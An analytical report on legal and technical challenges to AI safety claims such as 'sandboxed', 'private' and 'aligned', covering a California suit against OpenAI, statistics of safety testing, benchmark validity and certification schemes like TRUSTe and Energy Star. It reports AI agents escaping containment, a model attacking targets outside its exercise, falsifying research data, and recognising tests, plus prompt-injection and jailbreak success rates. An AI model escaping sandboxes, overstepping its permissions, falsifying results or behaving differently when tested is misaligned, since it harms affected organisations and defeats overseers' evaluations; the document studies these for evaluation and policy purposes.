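A suit by users may produce a clearer answer about another word, "private." In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because contractors read people's chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whether people outside the company read the chats is a factual question, and OpenAI acknowledges the reviews. The argument will probably be about whether users agreed to them and whether OpenAI's policies disclosed them clearly enough.

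### Was anybody misled?

Even a false statement may not be deceptive if it made no difference to anyone. This could be a serious problem for California's case. A ChatGPT subscriber has little personal reason to care how OpenAI contains its experimental models, because they use a released model with its safeguards on. Hugging Face had a strong reason to care, but it wasn't harmed by believing a promise about sandboxes, since it would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had never mentioned them.

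The state could answer that some customers prefer to buy from a careful company, as some shoppers prefer eggs from well-treated hens. It could also argue that organizations would have defended their systems differently if they had known how often agents escaped containment. Both arguments are plausible but need evidence.

Public nuisance avoids the problem because the state doesn't have to show that anyone believed OpenAI's claims. In the subtitle of *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, the California Attorney General complains that the public has to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That objection is to the experiments, and it would stand even if OpenAI had described them perfectly. The nuisance claim therefore fits the attack better than the deception claim.

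OpenAI could also answer California's claim that it falsely reassured people by saying that it had warned them. In November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI and four other AI developers under the same California statute. Their argument, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' warnings that AI could cause catastrophes. They write that the companies "have been frank" about the danger.

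A general warning doesn't excuse a specific false assurance. An airline that admits flying is dangerous but says it inspects every plane before take-off is still lying if it skips the inspections. California makes roughly this argument, alleging that OpenAI warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring people that its own safeguards were adequate. But the warnings do weaken the case against the vaguest assurances, because someone who had heard Altman say that AI might end the world would be unwise to take "core to our mission" as a guarantee.

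### OpenAI's answer to California

OpenAI has answered California through statements to reporters. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a fuller version of the statement, quoted by Smalley, OpenAI says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organizations affected, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for disclosing further incidents.

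These are better answers to the charge of carelessness than to the charge of deception. Other labs' problems don't make OpenAI's description of its own sandboxes accurate, although they might affect how much security an informed reader would expect. The repairs came after the attack, so they can't show that earlier statements were true. They could still greatly affect the remedy, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

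The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state's investigation did produce the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which is more information than the public has had from any product page. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the case in a newsletter later the same week, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety".

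### What a ruling could settle

An early ruling would probably decide only whether California's allegations, if true, amount to deception. Even that would be useful to every AI developer that publishes a safety framework. The judge could decide whether "secure" is a factual claim or mere praise when a company uses it to describe the sandbox around a dangerous model, and whether statements about internal research count as the kind of business claim that consumer law covers.

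A later ruling on the evidence could settle how much testing a company needs before it calls a sandbox secure. The ruling would be most useful if it specified what the sandbox had to be secure against. Evidence that the sandbox contained last year's model wouldn't be enough if the company was about to use it for a model that was much better at hacking.

A win for OpenAI could encourage companies to make vaguer safety claims. If courts treated "we take safety seriously" as puffery but punished "our test environment has no internet access" whenever someone found an exception, lawyers would advise companies to make only the first kind of claim. That advice already makes some sense, and a clear ruling would strengthen the case for it. Ferguson's reasoning about "bias" would reduce the advantage of vague claims by making sellers answer for ambiguous words, but it wouldn't help with phrases too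 empty to have a factual meaning.

Much of the product copy would still fall outside a ruling on research sandboxes. The bookkeeping assistant with an open internet connection might be "sandboxed" in a sense that no court had considered. California could also win without a ruling on the wording, since a judge might decide the case by finding the testing unfair or a public nuisance. A trial judge's ruling wouldn't bind other judges, although a published decision from a California appeals court would bind the state's trial courts.

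If OpenAI settles instead, it will probably do so without admitting that it deceived anyone. A settlement could bring better monitoring much sooner than a trial, and other internet companies like Hugging Face might reasonably prefer that to a precedent. It could also define "secure research environment", as Texas made Pieces explain its hallucination rate, but the definition would apply only to OpenAI, and its competitors could keep using the phrase freely. The other states could negotiate separately, so OpenAI might have to meet one definition of "safe for teens" in Florida and another in Arizona, though it would probably find it easier to follow the strictest one everywhere.

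## Can the properties behind the words be tested?

Even if OpenAI settled with every state and agreed on a single meaning of "safe for teens", somebody would still have to check whether ChatGPT met it. The same applies to "sandboxed" and "private". Without an agreed test, each seller decides for itself whether its product qualifies.

### What a test has to specify

To be tested properly, a claim needs a property, conditions, an assumed level of attacker effort, a pass mark and a margin of error. Suppose a seller says its sandbox has the property that code inside it can't contact unapproved websites. The conditions include the product's version and whether it uses its default settings. The attacker's assumed effort could be two professional testers working for a week with the source code, and the pass mark could be that they never reach an unapproved site. The margin of error shows how much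 luck could have affected the result, which matters most when the testers can try only a sample of cases.

Small differences in test conditions can change a result greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly, so a seller could truthfully report either rate.

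Security claims can specify the attacker's effort, as ratings for safes do. The testing company UL gives a TL-15 rating to a safe that resists 15 minutes of work with specified tools, so buyers can't rely on the rating for protection against a much longer attack.

### From "sandboxed" to "aligned"

"Sandboxed" is the easiest of the four words to test, followed by "private", "guardrailed" and "aligned". The table gives one possible claim for each.

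| Word | Claim | How to test it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | Code can't contact unapproved sites | Read the settings and try to connect | An unknown flaw in the isolation software |
| Private | The company deletes chats within 30 days | Audit its storage | Copies the auditor doesn't know about |
| Guardrailed | The filter stops 99% of a stated kind of attack | Try a random sample of those attacks | Attacks unlike the ones in the sample |
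| Aligned | The assistant never deceives its user | Watch it in many situations | Situations nobody tried |

An engineer can check a network limit in a few minutes. Checking that a company deletes chats takes longer, because the auditor has to look in backups, logs and contractors' files as well as the main database. No setting in a filter shows how many attacks it misses, so testers have to estimate the rate. "Aligned" is the hardest to test because calling a product aligned is a promise about situations that may not have arisen yet, and testers can't take a random sample of those.

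Some claims don't fit this order. Establishing that nobody can break out of a virtual machine is much harder than establishing that its network is closed. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw, which checking the settings probably wouldn't have revealed. And some guardrails are easy to inspect, such as a permission rule that stops an agent from deleting records.

### No failures in 300 trials

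Suppose the seller of a bookkeeping assistant tests it on 300 independent tasks and it never leaks a client's data. The seller can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation that set a minimum of 299 attacks for testing a 99% filter. That still allows about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the seller can't show that with 300 trials. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so to rule out more than one failure in 10,000 uses with the same confidence, the seller would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

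Larger tests can reveal rare failures. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no falsification about 60% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same question are closer to one trial than to 300. OpenAI also baited some very hard hacking challenges with poorly protected systems that the model had no permission to attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that Astra might still overstep its authority elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted systems and one unusual kind of task.

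### An attacker who learns

The 1% bound doesn't apply to attackers because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a filter always misses the same 1% of the ways to word a harmful request. Someone who tries 100 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and the filter will then fail every time they reuse it. Skilled attackers need fewer tries because they can use each refusal as a hint about what to change. Anyone can also post a successful wording online.

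A more useful result shows how the attacker's chances grow with effort. In one set of tests, OpenAI let attackers adjust their approach during a conversation, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. For malicious instructions hidden in text, OpenAI's automated tests found that Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. The security company Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would succeed. If each attempt had independently succeeded 0.21% of the time, the chance would have been about 3%. This comparison shows that a buyer can't work out one figure from the other, though it doesn't prove that the attempts were dependent, because Gray Swan used different attacks.

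A fixed set of attacks can also make the newest product look better than it is. OpenAI built one such set from attacks designed to beat its older models, so those models predictably did worse on it.

Even a test with adaptive attackers can't establish a maximum failure rate, because it shows only what those attackers achieved with a particular budget. Better attackers may later succeed more often.

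### The 2024 study of safety benchmarks

A test can specify all five things and still measure the wrong property. In 2024, Ren and colleagues looked for this problem in safety benchmarks by checking whether the models that scored well were simply more capable. They used 26 chat models, all now long out of date.

They began with the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results that varies most from model to model. The capability score of model *i* is

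*c*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ,₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ,₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ,₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

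where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety, ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
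| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
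| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first five benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test did. QuALITY and GPQA were on the list of safety tests because researchers had used them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. About half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Most of the bias tests and all the jailbreak tests were not, and more capable models scored worse on the safety tests for flattery and weapons knowledge.

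The choice of formula could matter as much as the property being tested. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it depends on both accuracy and calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a more capable medical assistant reads a smudged "1.0" correctly, the patient is safer, even if nobody was working on safety. But the seller shouldn't present the score as proof of special safety work, or assume that dangers that grow with ability have shrunk too. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

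### Benchmarks that disagree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same purpose, such as measuring bias or refusals, often ranked the models very differently. Some of the disagreement may be because "bias" covers several things, as "private" does on a product page.

In one question from BBQ, one of the benchmarks, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A BBQ score is often the only bias result developers report for a new commercial model.

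Companies choosing a model for an agent face a similar problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

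On the AgentHarm benchmark, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B ranked as the safest of 18 models. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A seller with a choice of benchmarks can probably find one that makes its product look good.

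Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion of their own. Models that did well on AgentHarm seemed to do badly at recognising harmless records when only seven models were compared (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was close to zero (0.02) with 18 models.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training made agents less vulnerable than their general capability alone would predict.

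### Pass, fail and how much it matters

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. This measure suits a network connection, which is either open or closed, much better than a chatbot, for which an insult and a set of bomb-making instructions can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. They also found that 81% test only for risks that people already understand, and that 68% use single exchanges, although many conversations go wrong gradually.

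Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for people who design benchmarks. To improve coverage, designers should list the risks they leave out, search for failures nobody has anticipated, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. When scoring and reporting results, they should adjust failure rates for how common each kind of request is, justify their severity levels, and report uncertainty, perhaps adding safety margins as engineers do. They should also write clear definitions that state whose values they reflect, record the exact versions tested, base test material on real use, and regularly revise the benchmark with the people affected.

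The adjustment for how common requests are is simple:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

An old model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful ones. After adjusting for how often people make such requests in real conversations, the estimates are about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate. Failures on hate are about six times as frequent, but those on self-harm could still be more dangerous, so designers need to consider severity too.

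In a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The total might help a regulator decide where to start, but the 12.5% rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two.

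### When the model recognises the test

Alignment tests have an extra problem because the model may detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than their predecessors.

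A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could spot a test when asked, not whether spotting one changed their behaviour.

Some evaluators already consider this a serious obstacle. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. OpenAI reports that Astra made such remarks in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Counting these remarks may understate the problem, since Anthropic found that its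 Mythos 5 model sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

Some evidence points the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its employees, with simulated tools, and found 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When it left out the tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, but much weaker evidence that Astra is "aligned", because the tasks came from one company's programming work and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

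### The comparison with cars and drugs

One reply is that tests of cars and medicines are imperfect too, and people are much better off with them. No crash test reproduces every accident. A drug trial in which none of 300 patients has a serious side effect leaves the same 1% bound as 300 clean runs of a bookkeeping assistant, but regulators can still approve a useful drug and watch for rarer side effects once more people take it.

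An imperfect test can be well worth having, and this applies well to sandbox limits and ordinary accidents. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake usually isn't trying to beat the test, so testing it on a large sample of realistic tasks and then keeping good records of what goes wrong in use could work much as trials and later monitoring do for drugs.

The comparison with car crash tests is less convincing for guardrails against attackers, because attackers, unlike a concrete wall, look for the weakest point. A safe is a better comparison. Buyers can use a rating that shows how long a safe held out and against which tools, and a filter's rating could give the same information.

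The reply is weakest for alignment, because an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which very few cars or drugs can do. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception. In 2015 the company admitted that their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI testers can similarly study real use, as OpenAI tried to do with its employees' tasks, but agreeing on what counts as aligned behaviour will be much harder than agreeing on what counts as pollution.

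## Do defined words and seals stay honest?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test with an exact limit and still polluted the air. That should worry anyone who wants safety terms to have fixed meanings or wants certifiers to vouch for them. A test can measure the wrong thing. The organisation that awards a label can profit from approving products, or never check the products that carry it. Buyers can also assume that an accurate label covers more than it does. Labels on cigarettes, websites and household appliances have each failed in at least one of these ways, though the appliance label later improved.

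### "Light" cigarettes

In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on mice could cause tumours. Public health authorities reasonably concluded that cigarettes with less tar would probably cause less cancer. The FTC specified a standard test in which a machine smoked each brand the same way and a laboratory measured the tar and nicotine. Companies gave brands with low readings names such as "Light" and "Ultra-Light".

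Machine readings of tar and nicotine in cigarettes fell by more than 60% in about 50 years, but the risk of disease didn't, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001).

Much of the drop came from tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine draws on the cigarette, air comes in through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Suppose a cigarette without holes gives a reading of 14 milligrams of tar. If air from the holes makes up half of each puff, the reading falls to roughly 7 milligrams, although the tobacco hasn't changed.

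The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers easily cover them with their lips or fingers. Smokers also want a certain amount of nicotine, and take larger, faster or more frequent puffs until they get it. According to *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes*, laboratories measure ventilation at 17.5 millilitres of air a second, and faster puffs typically dilute the smoke less. Since tar and nicotine arrive in a fairly fixed ratio, a smoker who gets the usual nicotine also gets the usual tar. In blood tests of ordinary smokers, nicotine intake showed little or no relationship to the nicotine figure for their brand.

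The companies did this on purpose. They had found that smokers gave up brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes to give the testing machine a low dose and a person a full one. They also knew of filters and tobacco treatments that might have removed some of the poisons. But a company that advertised a safer cigarette would have had to admit that its other cigarettes were dangerous, which the industry denied.

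Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s seemed to support low-tar brands, finding less lung cancer among people who smoked them. If the cigarettes had been safer, deaths should have fallen as they took over the market. Instead, the lung cancer death rate rose until 1990 among white American men and was still rising among women in 2001. Changes in how many people smoked could explain the trends without any benefit from the new designs.

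The word "light" did harm because companies marketed light cigarettes to smokers who were thinking of quitting, and many switched to them instead. The evidence that this reassuring word caused harm is much stronger than any such evidence for "sandboxed".

In 2006 a federal judge found cigarette makers liable under American racketeering law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred them from using "low tar", "light", "ultra light", "mild", "natural" and any other word that could make smokers think a brand was less hazardous. It also required them to publish corrections on five subjects, including the lack of significant health benefit from "light" cigarettes. The order bound only certain companies in the case, but a 2009 act of Congress banned "light", "low" and "mild" across the industry from 2010, unless the FDA allows them for a particular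 product.

Banning the words didn't get rid of the message. In countries with such bans, companies switched to "smooth" or sold the cigarettes in white, silver or gold packs, according to *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*, a study of Australian smokers. The ventilation holes in filters have survived too. The European Union limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* calls filter ventilation a key way of meeting those limits.

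A stricter definition of "light" would not have helped. A rule that reserved the word for cigarettes with less than, say, 10 milligrams of tar in the FTC's test would have been clear, but smokers would have been just as badly misled, because the test was a poor measure and the companies had the motive and skill to exploit it.

An AI company could similarly tune its filter to block a standard set of test attacks. The filter would get an excellent score but might do little against new attacks. Users can also undo a protection, as smokers did when they covered the holes. A sandbox that blocks the internet by default will pass a test of its default settings. If the block keeps customers from finishing their work, many will switch it off, and the test result will no longer apply to the product they are using.

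### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, awarded a privacy seal that websites could display on their sign-up and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay used it. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals like this one as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and gave every sign-up form a different email address, so the address that received junk mail identified the site responsible. The software also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers to look for spyware, and checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. For about half a million of the most popular sites, Edelman compared the results with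 the certifiers' membership lists.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, but a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

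A seal is useful only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) / P(seal)

so seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if P(seal | good) is greater than P(seal | bad). In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the good sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the bad ones. A well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

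Edelman's explanation is that bad sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy and could easily get the seal, so the finding doesn't mean that TRUSTe made websites worse. Certification is supposed to help buyers in a market for lemons, where they can't easily judge quality themselves, but a lax certificate can attract low-quality sellers.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every site that earned one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Those figures show that TRUSTe vetted applicants, but not that the sites it approved were trustworthy.

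A stronger objection is that Edelman tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. The seal concerned privacy policies, and its rules didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send. One certified site generated 485 emails a week to a single address. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practices generally. This is plausible, but the study didn't survey visitors. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

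TRUSTe's record on privacy was poor as well. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising not to. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and decided that none of them required a site to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

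The share of untrustworthy sites grew as TRUSTe's membership did. None of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on the January 2006 list were. This share is lower than the 5.4% in the table because the lists also included less popular sites. Edelman had no old test results and had to assume that sites hadn't changed, so the trend is less certain than the main finding.

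In November 2014, the FTC announced a case alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and that it had helped maintain the impression that it was a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, while a site could pay TRUSTe as much as $7,999 a year. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

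BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It seemed to do better, but the evidence is thin. If its 287 sites had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members did worse than other sites, though that difference could also have been chance.

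### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The US government's Energy Star label identifies appliances and other products that use relatively little energy. A laboratory can measure energy use, unlike trustworthiness, but until 2010 the programme mostly accepted manufacturers' results without checking them.

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the products received the Energy Star label. Two didn't, and the programme hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

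One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had approved it because its energy figures looked plausible, and probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner, pictured on the fake manufacturer's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor won approval in 30 minutes. When officials questioned a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, the investigators confirmed the figure by email, without any evidence, and got the label. Real businesses that found the fake companies on Energy Star's website then tried to buy products from them.

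Independent checks worked when officials used them. Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the laboratory that had supposedly tested it had no record of it, and a light bulb because it lacked results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner was supposed to have a safety file number from UL, but officials accepted an email instead. They never responded about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

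The audit showed that a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many had, because the investigators didn't test any real products. According to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*, the Environmental Protection Agency replied that a 2009 review had found 98% of the tested products in compliance. That review may have overstated compliance, because the agency acknowledged that it checked only high-volume products after they went on sale. Competitors sometimes caught problems that officials had missed. Their complaints led the Department of Energy to examine how LG tested its refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to remove the label from some models.

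App-store privacy labels also rely on the developer's own account of what an app collects. A researcher could check a label much as SiteAdvisor checked websites, by running the app and recording what it sends. Checking what the company does with the data afterwards would be harder.

### What changed after the audit

Energy Star stopped approving products automatically and began to require laboratory reports. It now also requires an independent certifier to review the results before a product can carry the label. The programme has more than 20 certifiers and 500 recognised laboratories, but not all the laboratories are independent of manufacturers. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains that a manufacturer can use its own unaccredited laboratory if it takes part in a witnessed or supervised testing programme.

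The checks continue after a product goes on sale. Under ENERGY STAR rules updated in January 2026, certifiers must test at least 5% or 10% of the models in most categories each year. The government can nominate up to half of them, and the certifier picks the rest at random. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* requires the certifier to obtain the products, have an independent laboratory test them, and report any failure within two business days. A model that fails loses the label and is named on a public list, although the manufacturer can dispute the result before the label is removed.

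EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that in 2023 certifiers tested 1,218 models and the EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%. This is the best evidence of success among these schemes because it comes from tests of products people could buy, rather than from paperwork or a survey of trust.

The figure doesn't show whether the reforms worked. The rate before them was 98%, but the earlier review concentrated on high-volume products, and if the EPA nominates models that it has doubts about, the later sample will contain more failures than a random one would. Some of the models disqualified in 2023 may also have failed their tests in an earlier year. The reforms clearly made cheating harder, because a made-up product such as the alarm clock can't easily pass a laboratory test.

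The test results also showed officials which products needed closer scrutiny. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications in 2023, but only 132 of the 1,218 tests. ENERGY STAR had already put some light bulb companies under closer supervision because their suppliers' products failed so often.

### What separates the better schemes

| Scheme | Did it measure what buyers cared about? | Who checked? | What happened to failures? |
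|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" cigarettes | No, the machine didn't smoke like a person | Laboratories, using a bad test | Few products failed, because companies designed them to pass |
| TRUSTe | Only partly, and it ignored spyware and junk mail | Mostly the sites themselves, plus users who complained | Almost nothing |
| Energy Star before the audit | Largely | Mostly the manufacturers | Occasional removal of the label |
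| Energy Star after the reforms | Largely | Laboratories and certifiers, before and after sale | Disqualification and a public listing |

Who pays for certification matters less than critics might expect. Websites paid BBBOnLine as well as TRUSTe, and ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* requires manufacturers to pay for tests that could lead to their products losing the label. AHAM, the appliance makers' trade association, has even administered tests of refrigerators and washing machines.

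It seems to matter more whether the organisation that takes the money also controls the label. TRUSTe wrote the rules, sold the seals and judged the complaints, so whenever it withdrew a seal it lost a customer and gained very little. An Energy Star certifier must report failures to a government agency that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's fee. AIUC-1 looks uncomfortably like TRUSTe because one company writes the requirements, runs the tests and issues the certificate, though its tests are far more demanding than TRUSTe's were.

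Random testing has to be frequent enough to deter sellers from exaggerating. If a certifier tests 10% of models each year, a manufacturer that exaggerates the efficiency of ten models has a 65% chance of having at least one tested in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A manufacturer that exaggerates a single model has about a 53% chance of avoiding a test for six years (0.9⁶). Many AI companies sell only one or two products, so Energy Star's testing rates would be too low for them, even without weekly updates.

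Penalties also have to cost companies more than they save by cheating. Losing the Energy Star label can hurt sales because many government buyers must choose efficient products and some rebates depend on the label. Losing an AI certificate would have a similar effect if hospitals or government departments refused to buy agents without one. But this would give companies more reason to cheat to get the certificate, so the checks would have to improve as it became more valuable.

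Even a good measure needs revision. By 2008, critics complained that Energy Star's tests hadn't kept up with technology, and GAO noted concerns that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate the results. The EPA now revises its requirements as products improve. The cigarette test, by contrast, stayed in use for decades after companies had learned to beat it, and they benefited from the low readings. A standard set of attacks for testing AI filters would need new attacks much more often, preferably ones that sellers hadn't seen.

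The label also has to match what people think it means. "Energy Star" on a refrigerator suggests lower electricity bills, which is close to what the laboratory measures. "Water resistant (40 minutes)" on sunscreen is similarly specific. TRUSTe's seal covered something much narrower than trust, and its name made that easy to forget. A mark for "network closed by default" would be less impressive than one for "safe AI", but a certifier could check it.

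Careful checking can be hard to do on a large scale. BBBOnLine's privacy programme issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones. BBBOnLine's less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. Energy Star combined checking with a large programme, partly because it could use hundreds of existing laboratories and tests that give nearly the same result each time. AI certifiers could probably check network settings and file permissions on a large scale long before they could do the same for alignment.

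A scheme that works can also get worse while its label stays the same. Energy Star is moving from the EPA to the Department of Energy, and ASA (2026), a trade association that supports the programme, expects the transfer to finish by July 2027. Nothing suggests that the department plans to weaken the tests, but shoppers would see the same logo if it did.
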